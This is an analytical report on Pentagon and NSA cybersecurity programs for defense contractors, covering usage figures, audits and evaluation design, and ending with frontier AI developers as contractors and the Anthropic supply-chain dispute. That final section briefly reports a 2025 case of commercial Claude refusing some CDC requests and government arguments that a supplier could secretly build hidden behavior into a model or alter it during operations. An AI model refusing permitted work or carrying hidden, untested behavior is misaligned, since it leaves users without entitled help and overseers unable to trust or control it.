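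MeriTalk reported that Bickley compared the 1,000 customers with 300,000 contractors, a ratio of about one in 300. Even if every customer were among the 80,000 companies that the reporting clause may cover, the services would reach just over 1 percent of those companies.

### Activity, repairs and attacks stopped

The largest numbers the NSA reports measure activity. In May 2024, its filter was handling 70 million lookups a day, nearly all of which would have been employees' ordinary internet use.

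The NSA's totals for blocked lookups are inconsistent. Its review of 2023 gives 10 billion blocks to date, but a flyer reprinted in the same document gives 1 billion. *National Security Agency Cybersecurity Services* (2024), an NSA flyer from that November, gives 4 billion. At 70 million lookups a day, 10 billion would be nearly five months of all customers' lookups, so most of them can't have been malicious. The 2023 review's summary describes the 10 billion as domains "processed and/or blocked", which probably explains the larger number.

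The share of blocks that came from the NSA's own indicators should show how much its secret knowledge adds. That share was 0.2 percent in the 2023 review (20 million of 10 billion) and 3.5 percent in the 2024 flyer (140 million of 4 billion). But it was 94 percent (3.2 million of 3.4 million) for a group of more than 20 companies supplying US European Command.

The number of blocks is a poor measure for such comparisons. A hidden program that tries to reach its operator once a minute causes about 526,000 blocks in a year, so six infected computers could account for all 3.2 million. The NSA says its indicators stop activity that would otherwise go undetected. To show this, the NSA would have to check whether the commercial lists soon added the same domains and whether the companies' other defenses would have caught the programs. Carnegie Mellon tried to make that kind of distinction in its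 evaluation of the 2011 pilot.

Repairs are better evidence than blocks because they leave attackers fewer openings. The 200 companies in the first round of automated penetration tests found 50,000 vulnerabilities and fixed more than 70 percent of them. The software can confirm a repair by repeating the attack. Up to 15,000 vulnerabilities remained open, an average of at most 75 per company, and an attacker may need only one. The total also doesn't show how many of the repaired flaws an attacker would have used.

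The NSA's best example of avoided harm involves companies that carry cargo and troops for US Transportation Command, which had once been unaware of most break-ins at its contractors. In fiscal 2024, the NSA found hackers trying to exploit known software flaws at several of these companies. It alerted the companies, which patched their systems within hours and confirmed that nobody had got in. But the NSA didn't name the companies or the hackers, so outsiders can't check its account, and a few successes don't show how often the service works.

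In its annual report for 2024, DC3 claims that its vulnerability program, which had been running for about seven months, saved contractors about $475 billion. Kalka's briefing puts the average cost of a data breach in 2025 at $10.22 million. At that average, DC3 would have had to prevent about 46,000 breaches to save that much, more than one for every two companies that the reporting clause may cover.

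The later estimates are much smaller. Kalka's briefing claims about $1.3 billion for 2025, which is the 128 repairs multiplied by the average cost of a breach and assumes that each flaw would have led to a separate breach. DC3's May 2026 fact sheet assumes that attackers would have exploited each flaw once a year. It estimates $2 million if companies had caught the attacks early and $97.7 million if the attacks had become breaches. Even the higher figure is about a thirteenth of Kalka's for the same repairs. The fact sheet is more credible because it gives its assumptions and a range, but it is still a calculation about attacks that may never have happened.

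### What the NSA learns about its customers

Under Enhanced Cybersecurity Services, a provider's reports to the government didn't identify the customer. The NSA now receives data on contractors' lookups and runs its own analyses to learn how foreign hackers target them.

Lookups can reveal sensitive information even though they don't contain the text of emails or web pages. They might show that someone at the parts maker visited a cancer clinic's website. They might also show which coating firms the company deals with, and it may want to keep that secret.

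The NSA replies that participation is voluntary and that a nondisclosure agreement protects what each side shares. A company can choose one service without the others, so it could accept scanning but keep its lookups private. The analysis also benefits contractors, because if five of them look up the same suspicious domain in a week, the NSA might notice a campaign that no single company could see.

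Some companies may worry less about what the NSA reads than about getting into trouble if it finds a problem. When ClearanceJobs asked Bickley about this risk, she pointed to the voluntary arrangement and the nondisclosure agreement. Companies don't have to report incidents to the center, but their contracts still apply, so if a test turns up signs of an intruder, the parts maker may have 72 hours to tell DC3. If it received a list of serious flaws and ignored it, prosecutors could also use the list to argue that it knew its security fell short, as they did with MorseCorp's uncorrected score.

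### Dependence and duplication

The NSA tells customers that the services are free because the Pentagon "currently funds them". If that funding ended, a small contractor such as a machine shop would have to pay for a replacement or do without. Small contractors might leave if they were charged, as many state and local governments did when their ISAC began charging. Relying on one filter is also a technical risk, because an outage or break-in at the vendor could affect every company that sends its DNS lookups there.

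Free services could also make an owner complacent, but the NSA says it chooses services that complement a company's existing defenses. It presents them as helping with several of the security requirements in the reporting clause, not as a way to meet all of them. A company that would otherwise have no filter or penetration tests would also keep the repairs it had made, even if it later lost the services.

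The choice of services can be confusing. DC3's *DoD Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Services* lists offerings from the NSA, DC3 and the Pentagon's small business office, with separate websites and email addresses. The NSA and DC3 both offer penetration tests, look for flaws in public-facing systems and block malicious traffic. The small business office's Project Spectrum also provides security assessments and training.

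Some of this overlap is useful, because volunteer researchers can catch what a scan misses and DC3's traffic monitoring covers connections that the NSA's filter can't. But the owner of a forty-person shop has to work out which combination suits the company, and the companies that most need help are the least able to compare the options.

### Cuts at the NSA

The NSA lost about 2,000 people in 2025 through dismissals, voluntary departures and paid early resignations, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NSA has met 2,000-person workforce reduction goal, people familiar say* (2025). By that autumn the agency had gone seven months without a permanent director, and a government shutdown had sent some of its staff home. Nextgov/FCW's *A leadership vacuum and staff cuts threaten NSA morale, operational strength* (2025) cites one person familiar with the agency's work, who said that short-term operations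 had suffered little but long-term planning was deteriorating. An NSA spokesperson replied that the agency was "unwavering" in its intelligence and cybersecurity missions.

Neither article gives the number of people who left the Collaboration Center, so the cuts may have had little direct effect on contractors. The filter and the penetration tests could also continue with few NSA employees, because commercial providers operate them.

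The NSA's contribution to the filter is harder to protect. A former official told Nextgov/FCW that analysts can spend months developing the access they need to watch a target, and that the opportunities shrink when those analysts leave. If the NSA found fewer new domains, the vendor would still block the old ones and those on its commercial lists. A machine shop's lookups would still work and its technician would still see blocks, so nobody there could tell that the NSA was adding fewer domains.

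## 2024–2026: Wider eligibility and the evidence on reach and effect

By early 2024, a defense contractor without a security clearance could have the NSA filter its domain lookups, but it still couldn't join the DIB Cybersecurity Program and receive DCISE's warnings. The Pentagon removed the clearance requirement with a rule that took effect on April 11, 2024.

### Who became eligible

The rule admits any defense contractor with "covered defense information" on an unclassified system that it owns or operates. The term roughly means controlled unclassified information that a company receives or creates for a Pentagon contract. The Federal Register notice shows how eligibility had widened since the program became permanent:

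| Rule | Who could join | Pentagon's estimate of eligible companies |
|---|---|---|
| May 2012 | Cleared contractors able to safeguard classified material | 2,650 |
| October 2015 | All cleared contractors | 8,500 in 2015, 12,000 by 2022 |
| March 2024 | Contractors with covered defense information on their own unclassified systems | At most 80,000 |

The program had been turning away more and more ineligible applicants. In 2016, 10 percent of its 80 applications came from ineligible companies. In 2022, 45 percent of its 266 applications did, or about 120.

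The coating firm that works for the aircraft-parts maker can now join if it keeps the wing drawings on its own computers. But a shipping company that carries military cargo and holds no such information still can't join, even if the Pentagon has designated it operationally critical and requires it to report cyber incidents. One commenter asked the Pentagon to admit these companies, but officials left the rule unchanged and said the program would refer ineligible applicants to other agencies.

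### A forecast of 8,000 members

The Pentagon expected 10 percent of the 80,000 eligible companies to join eventually, because about 1,000 of the 12,000 cleared contractors had already joined. At about 800 new members a year, membership would reach 1,780 in the first year, 2,580 in the second and 8,000 in the ninth.

Actual growth was about a fifth of the forecast. Kalka told Host that the program had 1,300 members in May 2026, two years after the rule took effect. The Pentagon had started from 980 members and predicted a gain of 1,600, but the program gained about 320. Cleared contractors were probably a poor guide to how other companies would respond, because they already had security officers and regular dealings with the government.

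The Pentagon also assumed that each member would file five voluntary reports a year. According to GAO's *DOD Cybersecurity* (2022), contractors had filed 4,371 voluntary reports from 2015 through 2021, or about 620 a year. Even if membership averaged only 500 in that period, that is little more than one report per member a year.

### What the Pentagon thought membership would cost

The program charges no fee, so the Pentagon's estimates for companies consist mostly of staff time at $108.92 an hour:

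| Activity | Assumption | Cost per company |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the rule | 30 minutes, once | $54 |
| Applying or updating contacts | 20 minutes | $36 |
| Volunteering reports | Five a year, two hours each | $1,089 a year |
| Attending quarterly meetings | Four eight-hour days | $3,485 a year |
| Digital certificate | Bought from an approved vendor | About $175 a year |

A company that did all of this would spend about $4,800 a year, while one that skipped the meetings and volunteered nothing would spend a few hundred dollars. The estimates leave out the time staff spend reading warnings, searching logs and checking false alarms, which could easily be the largest cost for a company that takes the program seriously.

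The notice also contains an arithmetic mistake. Officials estimated that 8,000 companies would spend a total of $217,840 reading the rule, but they multiplied the cost of half an hour by the number of hours instead of the number of companies. At half an hour per company, the correct total is $435,680. The error is too small to affect the case for the rule.

The Pentagon estimated that the government would spend $5.1 million a year to maintain the reporting system, plus $4.1 million a year on labor once companies were volunteering 40,000 reports. Officials wrote that wider membership would reduce the impact of attacks on contractors, but they didn't estimate by how much.

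### The pause in admissions

The program stopped admitting new members at some point before April 2026. DC3 then announced that it was "welcoming new partners", as Collins (2026) reported on April 6 in *War Department's DIB Cybersecurity Program Seeking New Industry Partners*. Neither the announcement nor Collins's article mentions a pause. Host's May article mentions a "brief" pause but gives no dates or reason. Host also reported that the main contract supplying DC3's labor was up for renewal in 2026, but did not link the renewal to the pause.

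The pause could explain part of the shortfall in membership. If it lasted six months, it would account for about 400 of the nearly 1,300 missing members, assuming companies would have joined at the forecast rate.

### From 16 members to 1,300

The program had 16 members in 2008, 1,000 in 2022 and 1,300 in May 2026. Membership grew by about 34 percent a year from 2008 to 2022. The DoD Cyber Crime Center gave the average as 24 percent when it admitted the 1,000th member, but at that rate the program would have had only about 325 members by 2022. Since 2022, growth has slowed to about 7 percent a year, even though the number of eligible companies has risen more than sixfold.

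The share of companies that take part depends on which companies one counts:

| Compared with | Companies | Members as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared contractors in 2022 | 12,000 | At most 10.8% |
| Contractors eligible since 2024 | 80,000 | 1.6% |
| Whole defense industrial base, GAO's estimate | 200,000 | 0.65% |
| Whole defense industrial base, Pentagon's estimate | 300,000 | 0.43% |

The 10.8 percent figure is an upper limit because some recent members may have no clearance. In 2022, when every member had to be cleared, the share was 8.3 percent. The 1.6 percent figure is the fairest measure of recruitment because it leaves out companies that can't join. It may be too low, since 80,000 is the Pentagon's upper estimate of how many contractors hold covered defense information. If only 40,000 do, the share is 3.3 percent.

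All of these percentages give Lockheed Martin the same weight as a forty-person machine shop. Weighting companies by the value of their contracts gives a very different answer. The five largest contractors receive about a third of the Pentagon's domestic contract spending, according to Nicastro's Congressional Research Service report. Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and Raytheon (now RTX) have all been members. If they still are, and General Dynamics and Boeing belong too, members receive at least about a third of that spending.

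Members then receive at least a third of the money. Their total share is about 34 percent if the other members win only 1.6 percent of the remaining two-thirds, and 67 percent if those members win half of it. The Pentagon has not published the true figure, but it may well be closer to 67 percent, because many of the program's early members were larger cleared contractors.

Even the weighted figure overstates how much military work the program covers, because a prime contractor's revenue includes what it pays its subcontractors, who also receive drawings. If the five largest companies paid half of their contract money to subcontractors, almost none of them members, the five would account for about 17 percent of spending instead of 33.

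Small companies do sign up for other kinds of free help. According to GAO, the small business office's Project Spectrum had 21,535 participating companies in July 2025, more than 16 times DCISE's membership. Project Spectrum doesn't require companies to sign an agreement on handling restricted threat information. GAO's figure doesn't show how many companies did more than register.

### GAO's sample of incident reports

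GAO's 2022 audit has the best public measurements of what contractors tell the Pentagon. DC3 received 1,575 mandatory reports between September 2015 and the end of 2021. GAO grouped reports about the same event, which left 1,443 incidents, and examined a random sample of 168. Estimates from the sample have a margin of error of up to 8 percentage points.

| Finding | Estimated share of incidents |
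|---|---|
| First report arrived more than 4 days after discovery | 51% |
| First report arrived more than 20 days after discovery | 20% |
| Company didn't know whether the attack had succeeded | 55% |
| Company didn't know whether protected information was affected | 21% |
| No clear answer on which Pentagon programs were involved | 20% |
| No contract details or government contact | 13% |

Reports are due within three days, but GAO allowed four because the records showed only dates, not times. The true share of late reports is therefore probably higher than 51 percent.

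GAO judged completeness using the most recent report on each incident. Only about 11 percent of incidents had a follow-up, so for most of them this was the initial report. DC3 officials told GAO that companies can't be expected to know everything within three days, and that they generally value complete information more than speed. But DC3 analysts had to ask companies for the missing details, and some companies didn't answer.

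DC3 couldn't enforce the deadline either, because that is the job of each contract's contracting officer. Some companies started the 72 hours only after an internal review had confirmed the incident, which could delay a report by weeks. Others didn't report at all. Several contractors found the SolarWinds malware on their networks but didn't report it because they hadn't seen it run or take data. Their reports would have given DCISE a better picture of how far the Russian campaign had spread.

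DC3 also learned of surprisingly few incidents under the clause, about 230 a year. If the clause covers 80,000 companies, only about one in 350 reported an incident in a typical year. Either break-ins were rare, or companies missed or concealed most of them. The Navy's reviewers concluded in 2019 that the Pentagon knew of only a very small share of break-ins.

The military's network defenders monitor connections between the Pentagon's networks and those of some contractors. GAO also found that the defenders had no procedure for telling DC3 or DCSA when they found an incident on one of these connections. DC3 officials didn't know that reports of these incidents existed.

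### How the Pentagon answered GAO

GAO has since closed its recommendations on both problems. To improve contractors' reports, the Pentagon began briefing companies on incident reporting in May 2023 and offered them free protective services. According to GAO's page on the recommendations, these services should reduce the number of incidents and therefore the reporting burden. Even if they do, they wouldn't make the remaining reports more timely or complete, and GAO closed the recommendation without publishing a new measurement of either.

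On the gap in information sharing between offices, GAO cites two changes. DC3 now gives Cyber Command and other agencies twice-weekly briefings on contractors' reports, and since July 2024 it has given Cyber Command's watch officers early notice of high-profile incidents. Both changes send information from DC3 to others, but the original problem was that DC3 wasn't receiving it.

### Other audits and reviews ordered by Congress

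The Pentagon's inspector general (DoD OIG) has looked mainly at contractors' defenses. It says five of its audits between 2018 and 2023 dealt with contractors' inconsistent protection of controlled unclassified information. In December 2023, 24 of the resulting recommendations were still open, according to *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (DoD OIG, 2023).

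A 2025 inspector general's audit of the certification program found critical weaknesses in how the Pentagon authorized private assessors, according to Shaw's *DoD Audit Flags Weaknesses in Cybersecurity Certification Vetting, Heightening Compliance Risks*. In March 2026 GAO found that the Pentagon hadn't documented a plan for a shortage of assessors. The Cyber AB, the private body that accredits assessors under a Pentagon contract, had authorized 92 assessment companies by December 2025. These audits support the view that many contractors are easy to break into, but they don't test whether warnings help.

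In 2020, the House and Senate versions of the annual defense bill would both have required a larger sharing program, according to Doubleday (2020), *DOD cyber official looks ahead to expansion of intel sharing with contractors*. Congress asked for studies instead in the final act. Section 1739, for example, gave the Pentagon until about September 2021 to assess whether a threat-hunting program on contractors' networks would be feasible and suitable, according to INSA (2021), an association of intelligence professionals.

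The Pentagon's 2024 strategy for protecting contractors drew on several of the reviews that Congress had ordered. It lists evaluating the effectiveness of "cybersecurity regulations, policies, and requirements" as an objective for fiscal 2024 through 2027, so this evaluation was still only planned sixteen years after the DIB Cybersecurity Program began.

### Counts and success stories

The most common evidence for the programs is a count of what they produce. DCISE has issued 17,525 threat reports since it began, according to Kalka, and DC3 has given members more than 110,000 hours of free forensic and malware analysis. Kalka's slide also lists 820 indicators for the program's whole history. The intended figure is presumably 820,000, since DCISE sent 131,000 in fiscal 2025 alone.

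The hours of analysis benefit companies directly. They would be worth about $12 million at the Pentagon's own rate for a security analyst, and a small company might otherwise have gone without them. Indicators and reports, by contrast, help only if a recipient uses them.

Individual successes, such as DCISE's early warning about Volt Typhoon and the NSA's alerts to transport companies, are better evidence. Kalka also told Host that DCISE's monitoring had stopped malicious activity on members' networks.

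Such cases show that warnings can work, but not how often they do. Agencies choose which cases to publish, and they rarely publicize a warning that came too late. DCISE issued 1,260 threat products in fiscal 2025, so even if only one in a hundred prevented a break-in, the office would have about a dozen successes to publicize.

No public study compares break-ins at members with those at similar nonmembers, which didn't get the warnings, and GAO's sample combines the two groups. Carnegie Mellon's evaluation of the 2011 pilot still comes closest to such a comparison.

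### Selection bias and the trouble with counting reports

Simply comparing members with nonmembers would be as misleading for DCISE as for the National Defense ISAC, because companies with good security teams are more likely to join.

The same bias affects opinions about the program. For GAO's 2022 audit, DC3 contacted members on GAO's behalf to ask for their views, so companies that had never joined had no chance to explain why. Eleven companies were willing to take part and seven did, including Lockheed Martin and Booz Allen Hamilton. GAO cautioned that their views couldn't be generalized.

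Reports of break-ins create a further problem, because a company can report only what it notices. Suppose 100 contractors join the program, and DCISE's warnings both block some attacks and help the companies find intruders:

| | Year before joining | Year after joining |
|---|---|---|
| Actual break-ins | 20 | 15 |
| Share that the companies notice | 30% | 80% |
| Break-ins reported | 6 | 12 |

The companies have a quarter fewer break-ins, but their reports double. An official who saw only the reports would conclude that the program had failed. If companies stopped looking for break-ins, reports would fall, and the official could just as easily conclude, wrongly, that the program had worked.

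Kalka's 2026 briefing lists "increased reporting" and "increased severity" among its perspectives on the threat. The increase in reporting could result from more attacks, better detection or greater fear of the False Claims Act. Better detection alone is a weaker explanation for the increase in severity, though companies may have become more willing to report their worst losses.

### The case for the programs

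Preventing break-ins is only part of the programs' purpose. The Pentagon also uses incident reports to find out what data it has lost and, Kalka told Host, whether ransomware has stopped a munitions supplier from delivering.

GAO's figures support this argument. An estimated 57 percent of the reported incidents affected protected information, or about 820 cases in a little over six years (roughly 700 to 940, given the margin of error). Even a late report could have prompted the Pentagon to change a design or a plan. But these reports are mostly due to the reporting clause, which applies whether or not a company joins the voluntary program.

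The voluntary program also doesn't have to prevent many breaches to be worthwhile. If all 1,300 members did everything in the Pentagon's cost estimate, they would spend about $6 million a year. Maintaining the reporting system and processing their reports would bring the total to about $12 million. That leaves out many of DCISE's own staff and the time companies spend acting on warnings. If the real cost is twice as high, the program would pay for itself by preventing two or three breaches a year, based on Kalka's figure of $10.22 million for the average data breach.

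That average is probably far too high for a machine shop, and it is far too low for the theft of a missile design, which could cost the military much more than the contractor.

Secrecy is another fair defense. An agency that explained exactly how it had stopped an attack might reveal which of the attacker's domains it knew about, so its best cases may never become public. Cleared auditors could still do an evaluation by examining the cases and publishing only the totals.

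Members' reports can help companies outside the program, because the Pentagon may pass on what it learns or an attacker may abandon a domain once members have blocked it. That makes low membership a weaker argument against the program, but it is still a serious problem if the aim is to protect small suppliers directly. In 2022, the Pentagon's David McKeown called the voluntary nature of companies' cooperation "the failing point", according to Government Executive's *Contractors’ Reluctance to Work With the Pentagon on Cybersecurity Is Leaving Vulnerabilities* (2022).

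### What a sound test would look like

The easiest improvement would be to compare each member with a nonmember that was similar in size, work and security before the member joined. The Pentagon has some of the necessary data, but officials said in the 2024 Federal Register notice that companies' certification levels and assessment scores weren't available to the program. The suspension of outside assessments in 2026 will make reliable scores scarcer, though Taft's *DoW Review Pauses Parts of the CMMC Program* notes that prime contractors may still require outside assessments in their subcontracts.

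The 2024 rule made 68,000 more companies eligible at once, but too few joined for it to serve as a natural experiment. If all of the roughly 300 new members were uncleared and membership cut their yearly risk of a break-in from 10 percent to 5, the average risk across the 68,000 would fall by about 0.02 percentage points, which no study could detect.

DC3 could get a much clearer answer by inviting applications and admitting a randomly chosen half at once and the rest a year later. Because chance would decide who got the warnings first, the two groups should start with similar defenses. At the end of the year, the same specialists would search both groups' networks for intruders without knowing which companies were members, so the comparison would not rely on companies to notice and report their own break-ins.

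If 10 percent of the waiting companies had an intruder, a test with about 430 companies in each group would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a reduction to 5 percent. Detecting a reduction to only 7 percent would take about 1,350 companies in each group. The smaller test would need about 860 applicants, roughly the number the Pentagon had expected to join each year. If one team could search one company a week, 17 teams could search all 860 in a year.

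One objection is that half the applicants would go without warnings that might protect them. DC3 could still send them urgent warnings, but that would make the program's effect harder to detect. The pause in admissions also kept companies waiting, but it produced no evidence about whether membership would have helped them.

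## 2025–2026: Frontier AI companies become defense contractors

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. All four are frontier AI developers, companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

The awards came from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which promotes the military's use of AI. CDAO (2025) said the awards were for developing "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps on its own. The office wanted to use AI in combat, intelligence and ordinary administration.

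CDAO called the awards contracts but didn't specify their legal type. A Pentagon notice in June had described OpenAI's award as an "other transaction agreement" for prototypes, and Anthropic used the same term for its own award. These agreements are exempt from most of the government's ordinary purchasing rules, so they don't automatically include the usual security clauses.

### Earlier and later deployments

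Defense and intelligence agencies had already begun using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms.

In August 2025 Anthropic agreed to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of the federal government. That fall it began talks about joining GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI models. OpenAI announced another deal with the Pentagon in late February 2026, just as the Pentagon was breaking with Anthropic. By September the Pentagon had begun deploying frontier models tuned for military use, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

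CDAO's announcement doesn't mention threat information, incident reports or help with security. Separately, DCSA gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. In June 2025, a month before the award, the government approved Claude for cloud systems that handle controlled unclassified information.

### When an AI developer has to report a break-in

The Pentagon's rule (eCFR) also requires companies with other transaction agreements to report incidents if their unclassified systems hold covered defense information. If an agreement's terms conflict with the rule, the agreement prevails as far as the law allows. The full agreements with the four developers aren't public, so outsiders can't check whether they include or change this duty.

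A company can supply a model without holding any covered information. Suppose a Pentagon engineer pastes the aircraft-parts maker's wing drawing into Claude Gov. Anthropic only delivers the model to the Pentagon or a prime contractor and can't see what users type into it, according to evidence in the California case that the government didn't rebut. The drawing never reaches Anthropic's systems, so Anthropic has nothing to report about it.

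If the engineer instead emails the drawing to an Anthropic employee who is building a tool for the Pentagon, Anthropic's email system holds covered information. The company would then have to report a break-in to that system.

### Whether the duty covers model weights

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. They may be the most valuable thing a spy could steal from an AI developer, but the rule doesn't mention them.

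The weights would count as covered defense information only if a law, regulation or government-wide policy required controls on them and they were connected to the Pentagon agreement. Weights of a commercial model generally don't meet the first condition, even if the developer also uses them in its Pentagon work, because it trains the model for customers of every kind. The rule's examples of technical information include software code, but only code with a military or space application and controlled access counts.

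An export restriction on a model would strengthen the argument that its weights pass the first test, though the rule doesn't settle whether they do. The case is stronger for weights that a company tunes for the Pentagon using controlled data, because the company develops them under the agreement.

Where a company keeps its weights can also matter:

| What the intruder breaks into | Does the rule require a report? |
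|---|---|
| An unclassified company system that holds controlled Pentagon documents | Yes |
| A separate system that holds only commercial model weights | Generally no |
| One unclassified system that holds both | Yes, even if the intruder takes only the weights |
| An unclassified system that holds weights tuned on controlled Pentagon data | Probably |
| A classified system | Not under this rule, because other rules cover classified systems |

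Keeping Pentagon work on a separate system is sensible security, but it leaves the commercial model weights outside the reporting duty. If an intruder might have moved from the Pentagon system to the one with the weights, the rule requires the company to examine both, but only to find out whether the intruder reached the Pentagon's information.

The duty also covers incidents that affect operationally critical support, but the Pentagon hasn't publicly designated any frontier AI developer as a provider of it.

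### What help an award makes available

An award alone doesn't qualify a company for the DIB Cybersecurity Program. A developer that only supplies a model and holds no covered defense information might not be eligible. Anthropic's clearance was high enough for classified warnings, but a company needs more than a clearance to receive them. The Pentagon publishes no member list that would show whether any of the four developers has joined.

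Membership would do little to protect a developer's commercial model weights. Members need authorization to use the government's information on systems that neither hold covered defense information nor support operationally critical services. Read literally, this rule would stop a developer without authorization from adding a domain shared by DCISE to the firewall blocklist for a separate system that holds its weights.

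A developer would also need permission to share the information with its foreign engineers, and it couldn't build the information into its products. That would presumably rule out selling a security model trained on DCISE's indicators.

Any company with an active Pentagon contract can use the NSA's free services, even if it holds no controlled information. The NSA's domain filter also avoids the restriction on where a company can use an indicator, so an AI developer could use it to protect systems on which it couldn't use DCISE's warnings.

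### The two uses Anthropic would not allow

Anthropic's contract terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means letting AI kill without a human decision. Anthropic couldn't enforce these limits technically and couldn't see how the Pentagon used the model.

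During the GenAI.mil talks, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar language in every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. Anthropic also argued that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law hadn't anticipated. If so, a promise to obey the law would leave some of them unrestricted. Amodei said the military makes military decisions and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

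Pentagon officials objected to giving a supplier a veto over lawful operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. A commander in combat could hardly wait for such a call. The government also cited a 2025 incident in which the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

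Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said, according to the radio station WFMD, that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the disagreement was more about who could set limits on the military than about what it planned to do.

### The supply-chain-risk designation

On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. He said that if it didn't, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services. Anthropic refused on February 26.

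The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and said no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on March 3. Later that week the Pentagon's Chief Information Officer ordered the department to remove Anthropic's products from its systems within 180 days.

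Michael set out the reasons in a four-page memo. He argued that Anthropic could disable or alter its model during a military operation, and that an Anthropic executive had already questioned one use of it. He also cited the company's "increasingly hostile" statements to the press. But on March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the determination, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that they were "very close".

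### Opposite rulings from two courts

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts:

| | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | The designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252, and Trump's and Hegseth's February 27 orders | The designation under 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| First ruling | Suspended the measures on March 26 | Refused to suspend the designation on April 8 |
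| Main ruling | For Anthropic on most claims, August 27 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, September 25 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin examined whether Anthropic could interfere with the military's use of Claude. Undisputed evidence showed that the company couldn't access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new version before using it.

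The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly build its own moral judgments into a model in advance. That is harder to rule out, because tests can miss hidden behavior. But any supplier could do the same, and the government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other AI models whose workings outsiders can't inspect.

Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing them, and that they had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. The Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

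The D.C. Circuit gave the Pentagon's judgment more weight. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing the financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September the majority found "ample support" for the view that using Claude in Pentagon systems was a national security risk, according to the opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

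On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take it, because the court has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

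The Pentagon began moving its work away from Anthropic without waiting for the outcome. In September, its technology chief said that 90 percent of its classified AI work had left Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). Vincent reported that the rest would follow by October. The move took longer than the 180 days the Pentagon had ordered, which ran out at the beginning of September.

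### The NSA and Mythos

The break was only partial. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model it was releasing first for defensive cybersecurity work. Later that month Axios reported that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using a preview version despite the designation. Reuters repeated the report in *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026) but couldn't immediately verify it.

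In June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to ensure it complied, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Parts of the NSA then lost access to Mythos 5, according to DiMolfetta's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). The supply-chain designation didn't cause the NSA's loss of access, and the agency may have kept earlier versions.

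### Security help that can end with a contract

Under the rule for the DIB Cybersecurity Program, either the Pentagon or a member company can end the company's participation at any time. A member that stops being a defense contractor must return or destroy the government's information if the Pentagon tells it to. The NSA's services also depend on current ties to the Pentagon. An AI developer could therefore lose both kinds of help in a dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance or weapons, even though foreign hackers would be just as interested in its model weights as before.

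It is unclear whether Anthropic lost any such help. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that the Pentagon canceled its contracts with Anthropic, but the government told the California court that the company's federal contracts had not yet ended. There is also no public evidence that Anthropic had joined the program or used the NSA's services.

The Pentagon has reasons to tie its help to contracts. The DIB Cybersecurity Program exists to protect military information, and a contract gives the Pentagon a legal basis for demanding incident reports. Officials who believe a company might sabotage their systems also have good reason not to send it sensitive indicators.

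But contracts also bring other disputes into the relationship. Procurement law scholar Jessica Tillipman studies how the rules for military AI increasingly come from contracts instead of laws, according to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026). If a company's access to threat warnings depends on the same contract that governs how the Pentagon may use its model, the Pentagon can threaten that access when negotiating those uses. Trade associations told the California court that other contractors feared similar treatment. That fear could make companies less candid about break-ins. However, the associations were describing lost business, and nobody has shown that a company withheld an incident report because of this fear.

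Anthropic and the government kept working together on security without relying on the Pentagon award. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies on Mythos before releasing it outside the company. It later gave government partners access and committed resources to securing critical software at no cost to national security agencies. On April 17, while the Pentagon was still defending the designation in court, Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss further work on Mythos.

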